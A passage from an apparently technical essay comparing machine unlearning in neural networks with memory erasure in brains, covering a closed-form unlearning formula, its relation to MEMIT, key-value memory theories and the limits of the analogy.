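$$\|(W^+ - W)X^+\|^2 + \|W^+X^-\|^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $W^+(\Sigma^+ + \Sigma^-) = W\Sigma^+$, where $\Sigma^+ = X^+X^{+T}$ and $\Sigma^- = X^-X^{-T}$. The solution is

$$W^+ = W\Sigma^+(\Sigma^+ + \Sigma^-)^{-1}$$

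with a generalised inverse if the ordinary one does not exist. Unlearning then subtracts $W^+$ from $W$.

In the two-neuron layer used earlier to test the argument from distributed storage, fact A activates the neurons at strengths 2 and 1, fact B at 1 and 2, and a third fact at 1 and 1. If only B needs protection, the formula removes A's output $v$ completely and leaves B unchanged. If the third fact needs protection too, the result is a compromise that removes 10/11 of $v$ from A's output, adds 1/11 of $v$ to B's, and subtracts 3/11 of $v$ from the third fact's.

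Kwon and colleagues report that subtracting the part for one class in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, lowered accuracy on that class and left accuracy on the others stable. They also applied the method to large language models. Because the formula needs no gradient descent, someone can compute one $W^+$ for each class and then subtract any combination of them.

However, the same formula follows from model editing without any biology. MEMIT's update is $RK_1^T(C + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}$, and setting the desired value for every target to zero gives $R = -WK_1$. If $C$ comes from the data to be kept, the update equals $-W^+$. Unlearning also already requires specificity and necessity.

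The sufficiency criterion is useful because most tests of unlearning check only that an ability disappears. Damaging a network's first layer would stop it recognising cats, but copying the intact layer into an untrained network would not make that network recognise them. Testing both removal and insertion would help researchers distinguish weights that hold knowledge from weights that only help to express it. Researchers could adopt this practice from neuroscience with any unlearning method.

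### Keys and values in brains and networks

The best case that brains and neural networks share principles concerns how they find memories. In *Key-value memory in the brain*, Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025) argue that brains, like transformers, may use one representation (a key) to locate a memory and another (a value) to hold its content. They compare this to a book, where the index locates a subject and the pages contain the information. Attention in a transformer works this way, much like the MLP layers described earlier. Gershman and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus stores keys and the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, stores most of the values.

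Some of their evidence comes from rats that received a shock in one place. A day later they froze only there, but after a week they also froze in a different place. A brief return to the original place made their fear specific again, unless their hippocampus was damaged. This fits the idea that the hippocampus helps find the right memory. People can also often tell that they know an answer before they can produce it, as if they had matched the key without retrieving the value.

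This division may be a better analogy for unlearning than the one between content and valence. A suppressed fact is still stored but harder to retrieve, while an erased fact is no longer stored. The division may also explain why relearning some facts brings back others. If unlearning damages a retrieval route that many facts share, repairing it by relearning a few of them would restore access to the rest. This interpretation fits Deeb and Roger's results, though their experiment did not test it.

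Gershman and colleagues take the idea further with a result about layers trained by gradient descent. Such a layer's weights equal its starting weights plus one term for every training step:

$$W = W_0 + \sum_n x_n^T e_n$$

Each term combines an input $x_n$, which acts as a key, with an error signal $e_n$, which acts as a value. They write that, in this sense, the layer never forgets its training data, although it may lose access to them.

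They illustrated this with a small network that learned to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones with at least 99% accuracy. After it learned to distinguish T-shirts from trousers, its accuracy on the digits fell to about 9%. They then multiplied the terms from the digit training by a constant, and the network could classify digits again without further training. They compared this with using light to reactivate a silent engram.

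The simulation is less informative about erasure than it may seem, because the researchers had to know the digit terms to strengthen them, and the final weights contain only the sum of all the terms. Suppose that learning digits adds 3 to a weight and learning clothes subtracts 3. The final weight is the same as if the model had learned neither task, so it contains no information about the digits. Someone with a record of the training could double the digit term and get a net change of 3 again, but the information would come from the record. In effect, the procedure adds a task vector back to the model.

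Light stimulation has a similar limitation, since researchers use the label to select which cells to activate. But the cells and their surviving connections are still in the animal's brain, whereas the separate training terms are not stored in the network. Gershman and colleagues call the links between brains and key-value memory speculative. Their broader suggestion that stored memories may never disappear is also hard to reconcile with the experiment in which killing selected amygdala cells apparently destroyed a fear memory.

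### Where the comparison fails

The brain's partial separation of a memory's content from its emotional valence depends on anatomy. A surgeon can damage the amygdala and spare the hippocampus, but a transformer has no part that corresponds to either. Its directions for harmfulness and refusal are in the same residual stream as everything else. Developers can sometimes remove a response without finding a separate location for it, as they do when they delete the refusal direction, but this doesn't give them a comparable way to remove a fact.

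Experiments on engrams also rely on marking cells while the animal learns. Ordinary neural network training doesn't mark weights in this way, and each step can change nearly all of them. Methods such as SGTM come closer to marking, but only by controlling the weight updates, which experimenters can't do in a brain.

Reconsolidation might let researchers change one recalled memory and leave others alone, but it has no known equivalent in a standard language model. Answering a question does not change a language model's weights. They change only when somebody trains or edits the model, and any of them can change then, whether or not the model has just recalled the target fact. Prompting a model to recall a fact before unlearning it should therefore have no special effect, unless the developer designs the training to use the resulting activations.

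There is also no good evidence that language models have a lasting counterpart of mood. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a persistent representation of a character's emotional state and did not find a convincing one. The emotional directions mostly reflected what was relevant to the current or next few words. The model can attend to earlier parts of the conversation, but this is quite different from the way hormones keep a person sad after they have forgotten the film.

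Some differences make networks easier to study than brains, so questions about erasure that remain unsettled in brains can have much clearer answers in networks. A researcher can copy a model, attack one copy and keep the other untouched, whereas testing an animal's memory may change it. Researchers can also read every weight in a network. At least for small models, they can retrain a reference model without the data to be forgotten, but neuroscientists cannot compare a mouse with an otherwise identical mouse that lacks one experience.

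Removal is also harder to complete in a neural network because its weights can be copied. Destroying a memory in an animal's brain destroys the only copy, but a company that erases an address from its current model still has to find and delete every earlier version of the weights.
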